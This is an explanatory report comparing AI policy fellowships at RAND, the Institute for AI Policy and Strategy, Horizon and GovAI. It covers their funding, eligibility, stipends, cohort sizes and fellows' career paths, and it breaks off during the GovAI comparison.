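# AI policy research fellowships at think tanks: RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and their influence on US policy

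## What a think-tank AI policy fellowship is and how these programs began

An AI policy fellowship at a think tank is a paid, fixed-term post in which a newcomer works on how governments should deal with artificial intelligence, mentored by a professional in the field. RAND, a large and old research organisation, runs one such program in the United States. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which is small and young, runs another.

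IAPS fellows normally stay for three months. According to *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, IAPS's guide for applicants, they may write briefings and proposals, review draft legislation, work on technical guidelines, organise meetings of experts, or spend the whole period on a single research question. Each fellow meets a mentor and an IAPS manager every week and presents the project in the last week. RAND's fellows can stay for years. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a recruiting notice for the RAND program, offered fellows mentoring from RAND's experts on their own in-depth research, and up to a day a week, on average, of work on studies that government agencies or other clients commission and pay for.

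In 2024, for example, fellows Romeo Dean and Christian Chung studied how countries might detect breaches of an international AI treaty and what those detection methods would mean for geopolitics, according to IAPS. Dean, who was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard, looked in particular at how far the major powers can monitor each other's progress in AI. Chung was a doctoral student at Princeton who had spent more than a decade as a foreign affairs analyst for the US government.

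### Why governments turn to think tanks

A think tank is an organisation, usually a nonprofit outside government, whose staff study public policy and try to get their findings to policymakers. They publish reports, brief officials and testify before legislatures. Some also do a great deal of commissioned research. Before RAND put Anu Narayanan in charge of its National Security Research Division, Narayanan had done studies for the Air Force, the defense secretary's office and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security (RAND, 2026).

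Governments could in principle employ AI experts directly, but they have struggled to do so. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded and runs the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, discussed the reasons in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He thought culture was a bigger obstacle than pay. Many technical people would accept a public-sector salary, he said, but AI engineers and government hiring managers have very different backgrounds and often fail to find each other.

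Hiring across that divide is also risky for the employer. When Zwetsloot was recruiting in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, he met candidates who knew the technology very well but had no policy experience. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI, which he considered a loss for both government and the technical candidates.

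Zwetsloot runs a program that exists to fill this gap, so he has a reason to stress it. But Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), a critical investigation of the money behind such programs, found that both their supporters and their critics attribute the growth of outside AI advisers largely to Washington's lack of staff with technical knowledge. They disagree about who should fill the gap and who should pay for it.

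### Research fellowships and placement fellowships

The word "fellowship" refers to two kinds of program here. A research fellowship, such as those at RAND and IAPS, is a paid, fixed-term post at a think tank in which the fellow does policy research or related work under a mentor. A placement fellowship, like the one Horizon runs, pays a person to work at a host organization, such as a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank.

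Horizon's program grew out of Zwetsloot's time at CSET, when he found few places to send technical people who wanted to move into policy. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a long-standing interest in AI, agreed to incubate the project and pay for the first class of fellows, because Zwetsloot had no registered nonprofit and had never run one. He then set Horizon up as a separate organisation and looked for other donors. By late 2023 these included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

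Accounts differ on how separate Horizon was from Open Philanthropy. Politico wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon. Zwetsloot said the relationship had been hands-off from the start, and an Open Philanthropy spokesperson said the organisation had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows.

Horizon fellows in the 2027 cohort begin with part-time, remote training from January to March, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The training covers how the federal government works and practical skills such as memo writing, and it ends with a weekend in Washington. In April and May, fellows choose which organisations to approach as possible hosts, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Once a fellow and a host agree, the fellow starts there full-time.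 In its call for that cohort, the Horizon Institute for Public Service offered one to two years of funding for posts in executive branch offices, congressional offices and Washington think tanks.

According to Zwetsloot, the host and the fellow decide what the fellow works on, and Horizon doesn't tell either of them what to think about policy. A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or an agency. In 2023, most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot kept pay well below private-sector levels because a higher salary would attract people who would not stay in a government job afterwards.

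In October 2023 Politico found current and former Horizon fellows in several Senate offices, on the staff of the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 makes some arrangements of this kind possible. Federal agencies can use it to borrow people from universities and nonprofits for hard-to-fill posts, and the lending organisation typically keeps paying them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Some ethics watchdogs object to such outside funding as a conflict of interest.

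The two kinds of fellowship overlap. Horizon has placed fellows at RAND, so a person whose biography mentions a fellowship there may have come through RAND's own program or Horizon's. IAPS sometimes pairs a fellow with a supervisor at a partner organisation. Three members of its first cohort did their projects with The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, so their fellowships probably felt much like placements.

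### The organisations behind the programs

RAND is a nonprofit, nonpartisan research organisation based in Santa Monica, California. It was 75 years old when the Los Angeles Business Journal's *LA500 2023* (2023) profiled its president. Its researchers work on education, health care, transport and national security, and AI is a small part of their work. RAND's *Stanton Fellows* lists scholars it hosted under a nuclear security program, including political scientists who were there before the AI fellowship existed.

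IAPS began as a project of Rethink Priorities, whose *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes the launch that way, and the two organizations remain closely tied.

[Correction: the paragraph just above is garbled; the next one replaces it.]

Rethink Priorities, a California think tank, launched IAPS and announced it in an introductory post. Rethink Priorities is also the fiscal sponsor of IAPS, which means that IAPS operates under its charitable status. IAPS relies on its sponsor's operations department and answers to its sponsor's board.

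Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, advises wealthy donors on where to give and directs their money. It started as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna and Moskovitz have provided most of its money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community among the causes it has supported.

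Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and working time. Many give to global health or animal welfare. Others focus on dangers that could kill enormous numbers of people, including engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Their concern about AI connects the movement to AI policy in Washington.

### From 2022 to 2026

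RAND's program began after Jason Matheny became RAND's president. He had been CSET's founding director and had then led White House policy on technology and national security. RAND (2022) announced his appointment on 7 June 2022, and he took over on 5 July. RAND's article *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), published that August, lists preventing technological disaster as one of his priorities, along with the competitiveness of democracies and addressing the decline of facts in American politics.

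In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND money for Matheny to allocate as he chose. He used it to start a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' award notice, *RAND Corporation*. RAND ran the fellowship under the name of its Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP).

IAPS planned to offer training from the beginning. Its launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, looked ahead to 2024 and included "talent pipelines" in the mission alongside research. At the time, its three teams covered AI regulation, international governance and China, and compute (the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models). The first twelve fellows finished in October 2024, and IAPS expects to take up to 45 for spring 2027.

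Several names changed in the autumn of 2025. On 1 October RAND merged TASP with the Meselson Center, which had worked on biological threats and emerging technologies, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND presented the merger as a way to combine policy analysis with technical expertise. RAND's *Site Map* now lists the fellowship under the new center's name. On 18 November Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and linked the change to its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

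Matheny was still RAND's president and chief executive in May 2026. CAST is part of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks Division, which Matan Chorev has headed since March 2026, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). RAND's *Staff* lists Steph Guerra as the center's director. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* records that Marron, formerly of the National Security Council and the State Department, became executive director in 2025 and that co-founder Peter Wildeford moved to chief strategy officer. Marron was still executive director when IAPS announced a new policy director in *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*.

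### Why such programs should work

Both fellowships are based on the idea that AI policy work is a scarce skill that people learn by doing. A fellow works on a current question, gets criticism on drafts from someone experienced, and after some months has finished work to show and contacts in the field. The fellow then takes the skill to a job in government, industry or another think tank. IAPS calls its fellowship "a talent development program", and RAND's recruiting notice referred to "new generations of policy analysts and implementors". An effective altruism opportunities board posted that notice under building skills and testing one's fit for a career. The board's later entry, *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, also lists direct impact as a reason to apply.

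A fellowship also lets an organization assess someone's work before hiring them, which matters if Zwetsloot is right that employers hesitate to hire technical people with no record in policy. The three IAPS fellows who did their projects with The Future Society later took jobs there. Of the other nine, one joined Microsoft, one joined RAND's fellowship, and two continued existing work at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the United Nations. None of the twelve reported a new government job at that point.

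The published evidence on careers is vaguer for RAND. A 2025 RAND job advertisement, *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*, lists the National Security Council, the Commerce and Defense Departments, Congress, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the places TASP's alumni went on to. It gives no numbers and does not separate former fellows from former staff.

Even a complete list of where fellows went next would not show how much the training helped them. Chung had worked in government for a decade before he came to IAPS. Jamie Bernardi, another of the twelve, had already co-founded BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses on AI and its governance. Selective programs pick people who were likely to do well anyway, so comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better measure of the training's effect than a list of alumni.

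Zwetsloot acknowledged to The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowship programs are also too small to meet the needs of either the candidates or the offices that want to hire them, and said that government needs permanent, in-house expertise. He has said he hopes programs like his will one day be unnecessary.

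## How RAND's fellowship works

RAND's AI fellowship was probably not open to new applicants in late 2026. In November, RAND's *Educational Opportunities* listed summer associates, the RAND School of Public Policy, military and homeland security fellows, and the Stanton nuclear fellowship, but not the AI fellowship. In October, the AI center's page directed people who wanted to get involved to staff jobs and mentioned students at the RAND School, but it did not mention a fellowship.

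RAND does not seem to have announced a closure, and its website is inconsistent. The site map still listed a "Center on AI, Security, and Technology Fellowship" in August 2026, but the educational page did not list one in July. Neither page is strong evidence, because organisations often forget to update site maps and RAND may never have put the AI fellowship on the educational page. The center's own page is better evidence, because a center looking for fellows would presumably advertise there. RAND may have ended the program, paused it or stopped publicising it.

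The center also changed directors around this time. Sella Nevo was in charge in July, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), and Steph Guerra had the job by December. RAND has not linked the change to the fellowship.

Most of the public detail about the fellowship's terms is second-hand, from three entries on the effective altruism opportunities board, one from 2025 and two from 2026. Both 2026 entries carry a notice that AI generated the text. They agree on the main points, but applicants should check with RAND on anything that depends on exact wording, such as the residency rule.

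### Who could apply

RAND took applications from people at every stage from undergraduate to mid-career. While a RAND fellow, Ashley Lin was about to receive a bachelor's degree from Georgetown University and was already studying for a master's there, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ashley Lin*. Lin worked on AI, semiconductors, energy and relations between the United States, China and Taiwan.

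Michael Aird joined the same fellowship from a much more senior position. He had co-directed IAPS until November 2023 and had previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, according to IAPS's *Michael Aird*. Lin was less senior but had already done research at CSET, the Special Competitive Studies Project and US Southern Command. Neither was really a newcomer, though two people are far too few to show what a typical fellow looked like.

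The strictest condition was that applicants had to be able to get and keep a security clearance, a government's permission to see classified information, though they did not need to have one already. For the US fellowship this effectively meant US citizenship, so green card holders were ineligible. The UK rules were more flexible. According to *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, British citizens could apply, and so could people who had lived in the UK for at least 12 months, as long as they had the right to work there.

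RAND has published little about how it chose among applicants for the AI fellowship, and it has not published an acceptance rate. It has told job applicants to use its employment site, where it also posts information about fellowships, and to send a CV, a cover letter and writing samples. Fellowship applicants probably went through something similar. RAND has published much more about selection for the Stanton program, whose applicants submit a project proposal and two letters of recommendation. A committee of RAND faculty and outside experts picks at most two of them a year.

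### Length, hours and location

According to the 2025 version of *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, fellows typically started with one year and could stay for up to two more. By February 2026, the typical first term was six months, with renewals up to three years. The February 2026 entry still used the TASP name, so RAND may have shortened the term before it merged TASP into CAST in October 2025.

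The maximum stay looks the same in both versions, but a fellow in 2026 was guaranteed only half as much time. A six-month term lets RAND risk accepting someone with little experience, and it suits a student on a break from a degree. It's less attractive to someone who would have to leave a permanent job or move across the country.

Fellows could work full-time or part-time throughout this period, and could work remotely. In 2025 they could also choose any of RAND's locations. The May 2026 entry listed a preference for Washington or San Francisco, which are close to federal officials and AI companies.

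### What fellows did with their time

Fellows' own research projects had to fit the center's research areas. In October 2026 RAND listed these as AI security, computing power, AI's energy needs, the overlap of AI and biology, resilience to biological disasters, technology policy and governance, and "mirror life", potential life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. The center was also developing AI analysts that could do its research faster and at larger scale.

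Public descriptions of the program do not cover how RAND matched fellows with mentors or how often they met. IAPS, by contrast, promises its fellows weekly meetings. A RAND fellow's experience probably depended a great deal on who the mentor was and how busy they were.

Fellows could spend up to one day a week, on average, on client-sponsored research, RAND's name for commissioned studies. For a full-time fellow, that comes to about 26 days over six months. Because the limit was an average, a fellow could in principle have worked on a client's study for a whole week and then not at all for the next four.

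In 2025 RAND offered client work as an opportunity, and nothing suggests that fellows had to take it. This was sensible for trainees, who could see how a study works when someone else sets the question, while the one-day cap stopped managers from using them mainly as extra contract staff. RAND sets the same limit for its Stanton fellows, so the AI center doesn't seem to have invented the rule. The February 2026 version of *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* still included the limit. The May entry did not mention client work, which could reflect a change in the rule or just a shorter summary.

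The cap gave fellows some distance from RAND's clients, but they still depended on donors, who pay for much of the center's self-initiated research.

### Was the stipend annual?

Both 2026 entries listed a stipend of $40,000 to $200,000 for US fellows, plus support with health and dental insurance. Pay in the UK depended on experience. The typical fellowship lasts six months, but neither entry specified the period the stipend covered.

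*Students Can Earn Up to $40,000 Through Prestigious Policy Fellowship*, a student newsletter by That Black Chemist, calls the amount annual. The newsletter is undated and its headline presents $40,000, the bottom of the range, as the maximum, so it can't settle whether the amount is annual.

RAND's pay for comparable people is better evidence. A Stanton fellow gets $75,000 for a full year as a doctoral student, $110,000 as a postdoctoral researcher and $137,000 as a junior professor. The highest salary in the AI center's 2025 adverts for experienced fixed-term researchers was $246,600. The stipend was almost certainly annual, because $200,000 for six months would have meant paying the best-paid fellows at a rate of $400,000 a year, far more than those researchers.

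On that reading, a full-time fellow who stayed for six months received between $20,000 and $100,000 in total. The low end, presumably for undergraduates, would be hard to live on in Washington or San Francisco and is well below the $70,000 that Horizon paid recent graduates in 2023.

### How fellows differ from residents and technical staff

The same center hires "AI Policy Residents" and "Technical AI Policy" researchers as salaried employees on fixed terms. RAND asks for much more experience at the start than it does from fellows. They are easy to mistake for fellows because fellows also write about AI policy for a limited time, and because RAND's internal titles for some of the technical posts in 2025 began with "Visiting".

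| Post | Advertised | Term | Annual pay | Minimum background | US clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow | May 2026 | Six months, renewable up to three years | $40,000–$200,000 (stipend, probably annual) | Undergraduate student | Must be able to obtain one |
| Technical AI Policy Research Scientist | June 2025 | One year, renewable up to three | $115,400–$246,600 | PhD, or master's and three years' experience, or bachelor's and five | Preferred |
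| AI Policy Research Resident | July 2025 | One year, renewable up to three | $115,400–$246,600 | Same as research scientist | Preferred |
| AI Policy Resident | April 2026 | Three years, renewable | $110,900–$183,300 | Same as research scientist | Preferred |

The backgrounds in the table are for associates, the lowest level in those adverts. The next level up, specialist, requires three more years of experience at each degree level. Undergraduates could apply for the fellowship but did not qualify for a residency.

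Residents also have less control over their subject than fellows did, because they mostly do the center's research rather than their own. RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist*, from June 2026, asks for someone who can take charge of major parts of a research project, produce analysis at short notice, brief senior policy audiences and support work with clients. It sets no one-day limit on client research. RAND's April advert, *AI Policy Resident* (2026), also lists supporting senior AI policy staff and coordinating with the center's biosecurity work. In July 2025, RAND did offer residents "some ability to align projects" with their own skills and career goals.

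The technical posts involve more quantitative work. In June 2025, RAND was seeking research scientists to build models and forecasts about export controls, AI chips and AI capabilities. They would also follow developments in data centers, chip factories and China's semiconductor supply chain, and do some coding or data analysis.

RAND's *Technical AI Policy Associate*, also from 2025, was a junior version with four salary bands ranging from $47,100 to $156,500. Someone early in their career could therefore have applied for a salaried job at the center instead of the fellowship.

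RAND required fellows to be able to get a security clearance, but only preferred this in residents, who were more experienced. For one AI security post with a two-year term, RAND was willing to consider supporting a US visa. A foreign specialist living in the United States might therefore have been eligible to join the center as an employee but not as a fellow. RAND has not explained why the clearance rule was stricter for fellows.

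Employees get more generous benefits as well. RAND gives eligible staff 20 days of vacation a year and extra pay when they take it, worth five percent of salary if they use every day. It also contributes to a retirement plan, but the contributions fully vest only after four years of service, so a resident who qualified and left after one three-year term could lose some of the money.

Fellows were probably not employees. RAND paid them a stipend, and on its benefits page it lists "sponsored fellows" separately from regular employees among the groups that can use its wellness program. RAND does not specify on that page which fellowships the phrase covers, so a fellow's exact legal status is unclear.

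In 2025 RAND hired residents for one year at a time and described the short appointment as a way to create urgency. By April 2026 it was hiring them for three years. Over roughly the same period, the fellowship's usual first term fell from a year to six months.

Residents gained job security, but the top salary for a specialist fell about 12 percent, from $209,000 in July 2025 to $183,300 in April 2026. RAND also left the highest level, expert, out of the April advert. In January, RAND's advert for an *AI Policy Research Resident* offered $88,000 to $211,900, so pay at the center seems to have been changing.

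In August 2026 *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* still carried an advert for a full-time AI Security Resident at the center. Two months later, the fellowship was missing from the center's own page. RAND seems to have come to prefer experienced people on longer contracts, but this is an inference from adverts, and RAND may have had other reasons, such as a change in funding.

### How many fellows there have been

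RAND does not appear to publish the number or names of the AI fellows it has hosted, though it gives such details for other programs. RAND (2026) introduced that year's 14 summer associates individually and put the total since 1960 at almost 1,700. RAND also lists every Stanton fellow since 2010 with their degrees, and notes the years when it hosted none.

The AI center's public staff page lists only its seven leaders. RAND said in June 2026 that the center had more than 75 people, but didn't separate fellows from residents and permanent researchers. Outsiders can't tell from this how selective the fellowship was, how many fellows had their fellowships renewed or what share went into government.

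There don't seem to be any detailed public accounts by fellows either. Biographies like Lin's and Aird's give a title and sometimes a list of topics, but they don't cover whether the mentoring was good, whether fellows really chose their own projects or how much client work they did. IAPS has published more about its fellowship, including the names, projects and next jobs of its first twelve fellows.

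### What a newcomer gains and risks

The fellowship's biggest benefit is probably credibility. Six months at RAND gives a technical person something to show the hesitant employers Zwetsloot described. Government officials know RAND, and a report that has passed its review is more persuasive than a blog post by an unknown graduate student.

Fellows also worked near people who advise governments. In its July 2025 advert, RAND promised residents "access to extensive government and industry connections" and said that the White House, federal agencies and the EU and UK governments regularly used the center's research. These claims come from recruitment material aimed at residents, but a fellow at the same center would still have had a better view of that work than almost anyone outside it, and a chance to get to know the people doing it.

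Large contract research organisations like RAND have drawbacks for beginners. RAND's review process takes time, so a fellow with a six-month term might have had to leave or get a renewal before a long report came out. Some of the work never becomes public. In June 2025 RAND told prospective technical researchers that it regularly advised "key stakeholders" in addition to publishing research. A fellow who spends months on private advice has less to show the next employer, though the advice may do more good than a report.

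The clearance rule could also be frustrating. Fellows had to be eligible for a security clearance, but government background checks can take many months, and RAND has not publicly promised to put every fellow through them. Some fellows may have met the requirement and left without ever holding a clearance.

Fellows also faced a more ordinary financial risk, since anyone on a six-month term had to start thinking about the next job almost immediately, with no guarantee of renewal. RAND's adverts for residents mention options for longer-term employment, whereas the public entries for the fellowship mention only renewals and point readers to staff positions elsewhere. If RAND reopens the program, applicants would benefit from asking how many past fellows had their terms renewed, who their mentor would be, and whether their project could realistically get through review before the first term ends.

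## How the IAPS fellowship works, and how it compares with similar programs

The next IAPS cohort starts on 22 February 2027 and finishes on 14 May.

### Selection

Applications for spring 2027 have closed. IAPS planned to reply to everyone by mid-October and to ask those who advanced for a written task and a short recorded interview. Live interviews were to follow in November, with final decisions in early December.

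IAPS looks mainly for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. Research and writing skills help, and so does experience in government, particularly the US government, but IAPS requires neither. It doesn't expect technical expertise, but applicants need to show that they know the topics IAPS works on.

IAPS assessed applications for its first cohort in 2024 mainly on anonymised answers to set questions. It asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on them, and it turned down requests to meet the staff who were choosing the fellows. These rules make favouritism harder, which matters in a small field where many people already know each other. IAPS can probably learn more about how well someone explains things from a recorded interview, but an interview can't be anonymous in the same way, so it gives less protection against favouritism.

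The fellowship is open to many people whom RAND's security clearance rule would exclude. IAPS can hire in many countries, and fellows can work remotely. However, anyone who wants to spend the whole program in Washington must already have the right to work in the United States, because IAPS does not sponsor US or UK work visas.

### From matching to the final presentation

After choosing its fellows, IAPS asks which projects and mentors they prefer and looks for a match among its own researchers and outside contacts. Mentors make the final decision on whether to work with a fellow. The 2026 mentors included Onni Aarne, who leads IAPS's research on compute policy, Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society, and Mauricio Baker, who works at RAND and Oxford on how countries could verify international AI agreements. An IAPS fellow can therefore work under a RAND researcher without joining RAND's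 program.

Giving mentors a veto is sensible, since a reluctant mentor is unlikely to put much time into a fellow. But it also means that fellows may not get the mentor or project that attracted them to apply.

All fellows spend the first two weeks, from 22 February to 5 March, in Washington. IAPS helps pay for travel and accommodation. Fellows meet their mentors, take training on AI systems and policy problems, work on their project plans, and go to roundtables, policy briefings and informal gatherings. Recruiting speakers for these weeks is a large part of the job described in IAPS's *(Senior) Programs Associate*, a 2025 advert for someone to help run the fellowship. The associate would bring in policymakers and AI experts and organise events for 10 to 120 people.

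Fellows then spend ten weeks working on their projects under supervision, in Washington, in London or remotely. Those in Washington get a desk, daily lunch and regular events at the IAPS office. London also has an office, but fewer organised activities. Remote fellows miss most of this, which may be a real loss, because IAPS reports that Washington fellows call their relationships with other fellows one of the most valuable parts of the program.

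More than half of the last cohort stayed on after their final presentations, extending their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks, for a total of 16 to 24 weeks. The longest stays were close to the six months that RAND's fellows typically got as a first term.

IAPS has not explained why so many fellows extend their stay. Some probably need longer to finish a report, and others may not have found their next job. Ten weeks is a short time to learn a policy area, write something original about it and respond to comments, so a newcomer on the spring program should probably plan for an extension.

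### The Research and Applied tracks

Spring 2027 fellows join one of two tracks. On the Research track, a fellow chooses a question with a supervisor in the first few weeks, then leads the analysis and writing. The fellow gets regular comments on methods and drafts, and aims to produce publishable work.

The Applied track is for people who want to do policy work other than research. Past fellows have run workshops, helped assess grant applications and collaborated on policy memos. IAPS recommends it to people from related fields, such as government, event organising or grantmaking, and to researchers who want to move into more practical jobs. Applicants can express interest in both tracks and let IAPS decide, and can sometimes switch after getting an offer.

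Applied fellows are harder for outsiders to judge than fellows who write reports, because hardly anyone who wasn't at a workshop can tell how much a fellow contributed to it. Applied work may still be better preparation for many policy jobs, which involve more organising and persuading than writing long papers.

On both tracks, IAPS fellows now typically work within their supervisor's existing program. IAPS also accepts a limited number of independent proposals from people with a particularly strong idea and the skills to carry it out. This looks like a change from summer 2026, when Effective Altruism New Zealand's listing for that cohort, *AI Policy Fellowship*, described fellows as conducting "an independent AI policy project".

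In 2024 IAPS told applicants that fellows would "work on the supervisor's agenda", for example by assisting with research or co-writing policy briefs. For the autumn 2025 cohort, according to Opportunities for Everyone's *Applications are now open for the fully-funded IAPS AI Policy Fellowship 2025*, each project was to be set in partnership with the fellow. Opportunities for Africans described the summer 2026 projects the same way. IAPS has since returned to something like its original model, but it still describes projects as a joint choice, so the practice may have changed less than the wording.

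A beginner who joins a supervisor's program gets a supervisor who knows the subject and needs the work, and doesn't have to spend a month finding out that a question is unanswerable or that nobody in government cares about it. This arrangement should also make mentors easier to recruit, which matters if IAPS needs enough of them for 45 fellows. The main drawback is that fellows get less practice at choosing a good question, which is one of the hardest parts of research. They may also find it harder to show a future employer which ideas were their own.

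### Coaching

While the mentor deals with the substance of the project, a fellowship coordinator coaches each fellow every week on project management, productivity and what to do next. Fellows can also get comments from IAPS researchers at weekly work-in-progress sessions.

The career help is hands-on. Under the 2025 job advert, the new associate would help fellows write career plans, track those plans, and talk to people elsewhere in AI policy to find possible openings. The associate would also check on fellows' progress and manage relations with their mentors. The 2026 version of IAPS's *(Senior) Programs Associate* adds that AI policy organisations send IAPS dozens of requests for referrals. IAPS is partly a recruiter for the field, and some fellows may benefit more from an introduction than from the training.

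Good coaching for all 45 fellows in a full spring cohort depends on having enough staff. In early 2026 the programs team had a director and a manager and was hiring one or two more people. If it hired two and all four people coached, each would have about 11 fellows. That seems feasible, though they would also have to run everything else.

### Pay

Fellows on the spring 2027 program get $18,000 for three months of full-time work, and senior fellows get $24,000. Those who spend the whole program in Washington or London get an extra $3,000. In summer 2026 the stipends were $15,000 and $22,000, according to On Think Tanks' *Summer 2026 IAPS AI Policy Fellowship*. The annual rates below are four times the stipend, which is how IAPS annualized stipends in its 2024 call.

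| Cohort | Fellow: stipend (annual rate) | Senior fellow: stipend (annual rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $15,000 ($60,000) | No separate rate |
| Autumn 2025 and summer 2026 | $15,000 ($60,000) | $22,000 ($88,000) |
| Spring 2027, remote | $18,000 ($72,000) | $24,000 ($96,000) |
| Spring 2027, Washington or London | $21,000 ($84,000) | $27,000 ($108,000) |

The basic stipend rose by 20 percent for fellows and 9 percent for senior fellows. Fellows had received the same $15,000 since 2024, so part of their increase makes up for inflation.

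Annual rates help in comparing the stipend with salaries, but fellows can count on only three months of funding. IAPS partly offsets this with access to healthcare benefits, $500 for professional development and, in select cases, financial help moving to a new job. It also lets a few exceptional candidates join part-time, with a proportionate stipend.

### Cohort size and the selection rate

IAPS planned to take 10 fellows in 2024 and took 12. IAPS (2025) reported a cohort of 29 for 2025, but *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists 27 people. The 2026 roster lists 28. If IAPS fills all 45 places in spring 2027, that cohort will be about 60 percent larger than the 2026 one.

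Cohorts are also starting closer together. The first three started in July 2024, September 2025 and June 2026, and the fourth will start less than nine months after the third. In early 2026, IAPS planned to run two cohorts a year with about 30 fellows each. It ran only one that year, so the larger spring cohort may partly be meant to catch up.

IAPS selected 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants for its 2025 fellowship, a rate of about 0.5 percent. The low rate is weak evidence that the fellows are extraordinary, because it depends as much on who applies as on who is accepted.

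Many people can apply to the IAPS fellowship because it is paid, takes remote fellows from many countries, and has no degree requirement. General opportunity websites such as Opportunities for Africans and Opportunities for Everyone advertise it to large audiences, many of whom have no connection to AI policy. If only one applicant in ten was a realistic candidate in 2025, the realistic candidates had about a 5 percent chance of selection. If IAPS advertised twice as widely, its selection rate could halve without the fellows getting any better.

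Having so many applications also makes selection harder. Spending five minutes on each of 5,600 applications would take one person about 470 hours, or nearly 12 weeks of full-time reading. In 2025 IAPS was still looking for the second member of its programs team. Other staff could help, but the first reading was probably quick, and reviewers miss good candidates when they read quickly. Many of the applicants IAPS rejected may have been about as promising as those it accepted.

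The acceptance rate shows that far more people want to enter AI policy through this program than IAPS can train, so IAPS can be selective about experience, topic and fit with a mentor. The number of applicants who reached the live interview would be a better measure of the competition, but IAPS does not appear to publish it.

### Are the fellows newcomers?

IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows, up from five of 27 the year before. One of the ten, Yvette Bourcicot, had been Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Army for Manpower and Reserve Affairs, leading teams that developed personnel policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians. Earlier, she had co-written the Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons. Another, Gabriela Ramos, had led UNESCO's work on a global AI ethics agreement that 194 countries adopted.

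Neither of them was really new to AI policy, but they may have been new to IAPS's main concern, the risks and effects of the most advanced AI models. IAPS could also give them time to study the subject and contacts among the people who work on it.

Other fellows were new to either AI or policy. Fabio Garcia, a Marine Corps pilot, had used AI agents to speed up a military planning process. Robert Greer was a professor who studied public finance and administration. Matteo Bulloni had a doctorate in bioengineering and was moving into AI safety and governance. Zwetsloot found technical candidates like Bulloni hard to place.

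The beginners were mostly among the 18 ordinary fellows, ten of whom were students. Randy Chang, for example, was a second-year undergraduate at the University of North Carolina. But not every student was a beginner. Tom Steer, a master's student at Yale, had spent six years in the UK government and had advised the UK AI Security Institute on testing models for misuse.

Several fellows had already done another AI fellowship. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat, had just finished one at GovAI, a think tank that runs a similar program. Severin Field and Kristina Kempkey had both been through MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. People who do well in one program can cite it when they apply to the next, so the same few people may get several places while thousands of applicants get none.

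The 2026 fellows are therefore better described as career changers than as newcomers. This matters when judging the program by its fellows' next jobs, because a senior government post would be much stronger evidence of the program's effect for Chang than for Bourcicot.

Job cuts elsewhere may partly explain why so many experienced people want a three-month post. Four of the 15 senior fellows across 2025 and 2026 had worked at USAID, the foreign aid agency that the US government dismantled in 2025. Several others seem to have kept their main jobs. The biographies of Greer, Garcia and Ben Carroll of the UK AI Security Institute describe current posts, which suggests that they took leave or did the fellowship part-time.

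### GovAI and the Federation of American Scientists

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs the program most like IAPS's, on a larger scale. GovAI began at Yale in 2016 and is now independent, with offices in London and Washington. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of participants in the three-month fellowship that year as 74 in the director's note and 81 in the section on training. GovAI does not explain the difference. With 18,000 applications, the selection rate was between 0.4 and 0.5 percent on either count.

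More recent acceptance rates also reveal little. Two GovAI job adverts from August 2026, *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* and *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, give rates of 0.5 percent for London and 0.2 percent for Washington respectively. London takes 40 to 50 people at a time and Washington about 20. If each cohort attracted around 10,000 applications, the difference in cohort size would explain nearly all of the difference in rates.

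GovAI's next fellowships run for 12 weeks from 18 January 2027. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, fellows in Washington receive $21,000, the same amount IAPS pays an ordinary fellow there. In London, GovAI pays £12,000. IAPS probably pays more there, since its $21,000 is worth more than £12,000 if the pound is below $1.75. However, GovAI can sponsor temporary visas for London.

Selection at GovAI starts with a written application and, for some candidates, a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. Candidates then face a paid work test, an interview and reference checks, in that order. An automated test can narrow down thousands of people with little effort, but abstract reasoning is rather different from the policy judgement that both organisations want.

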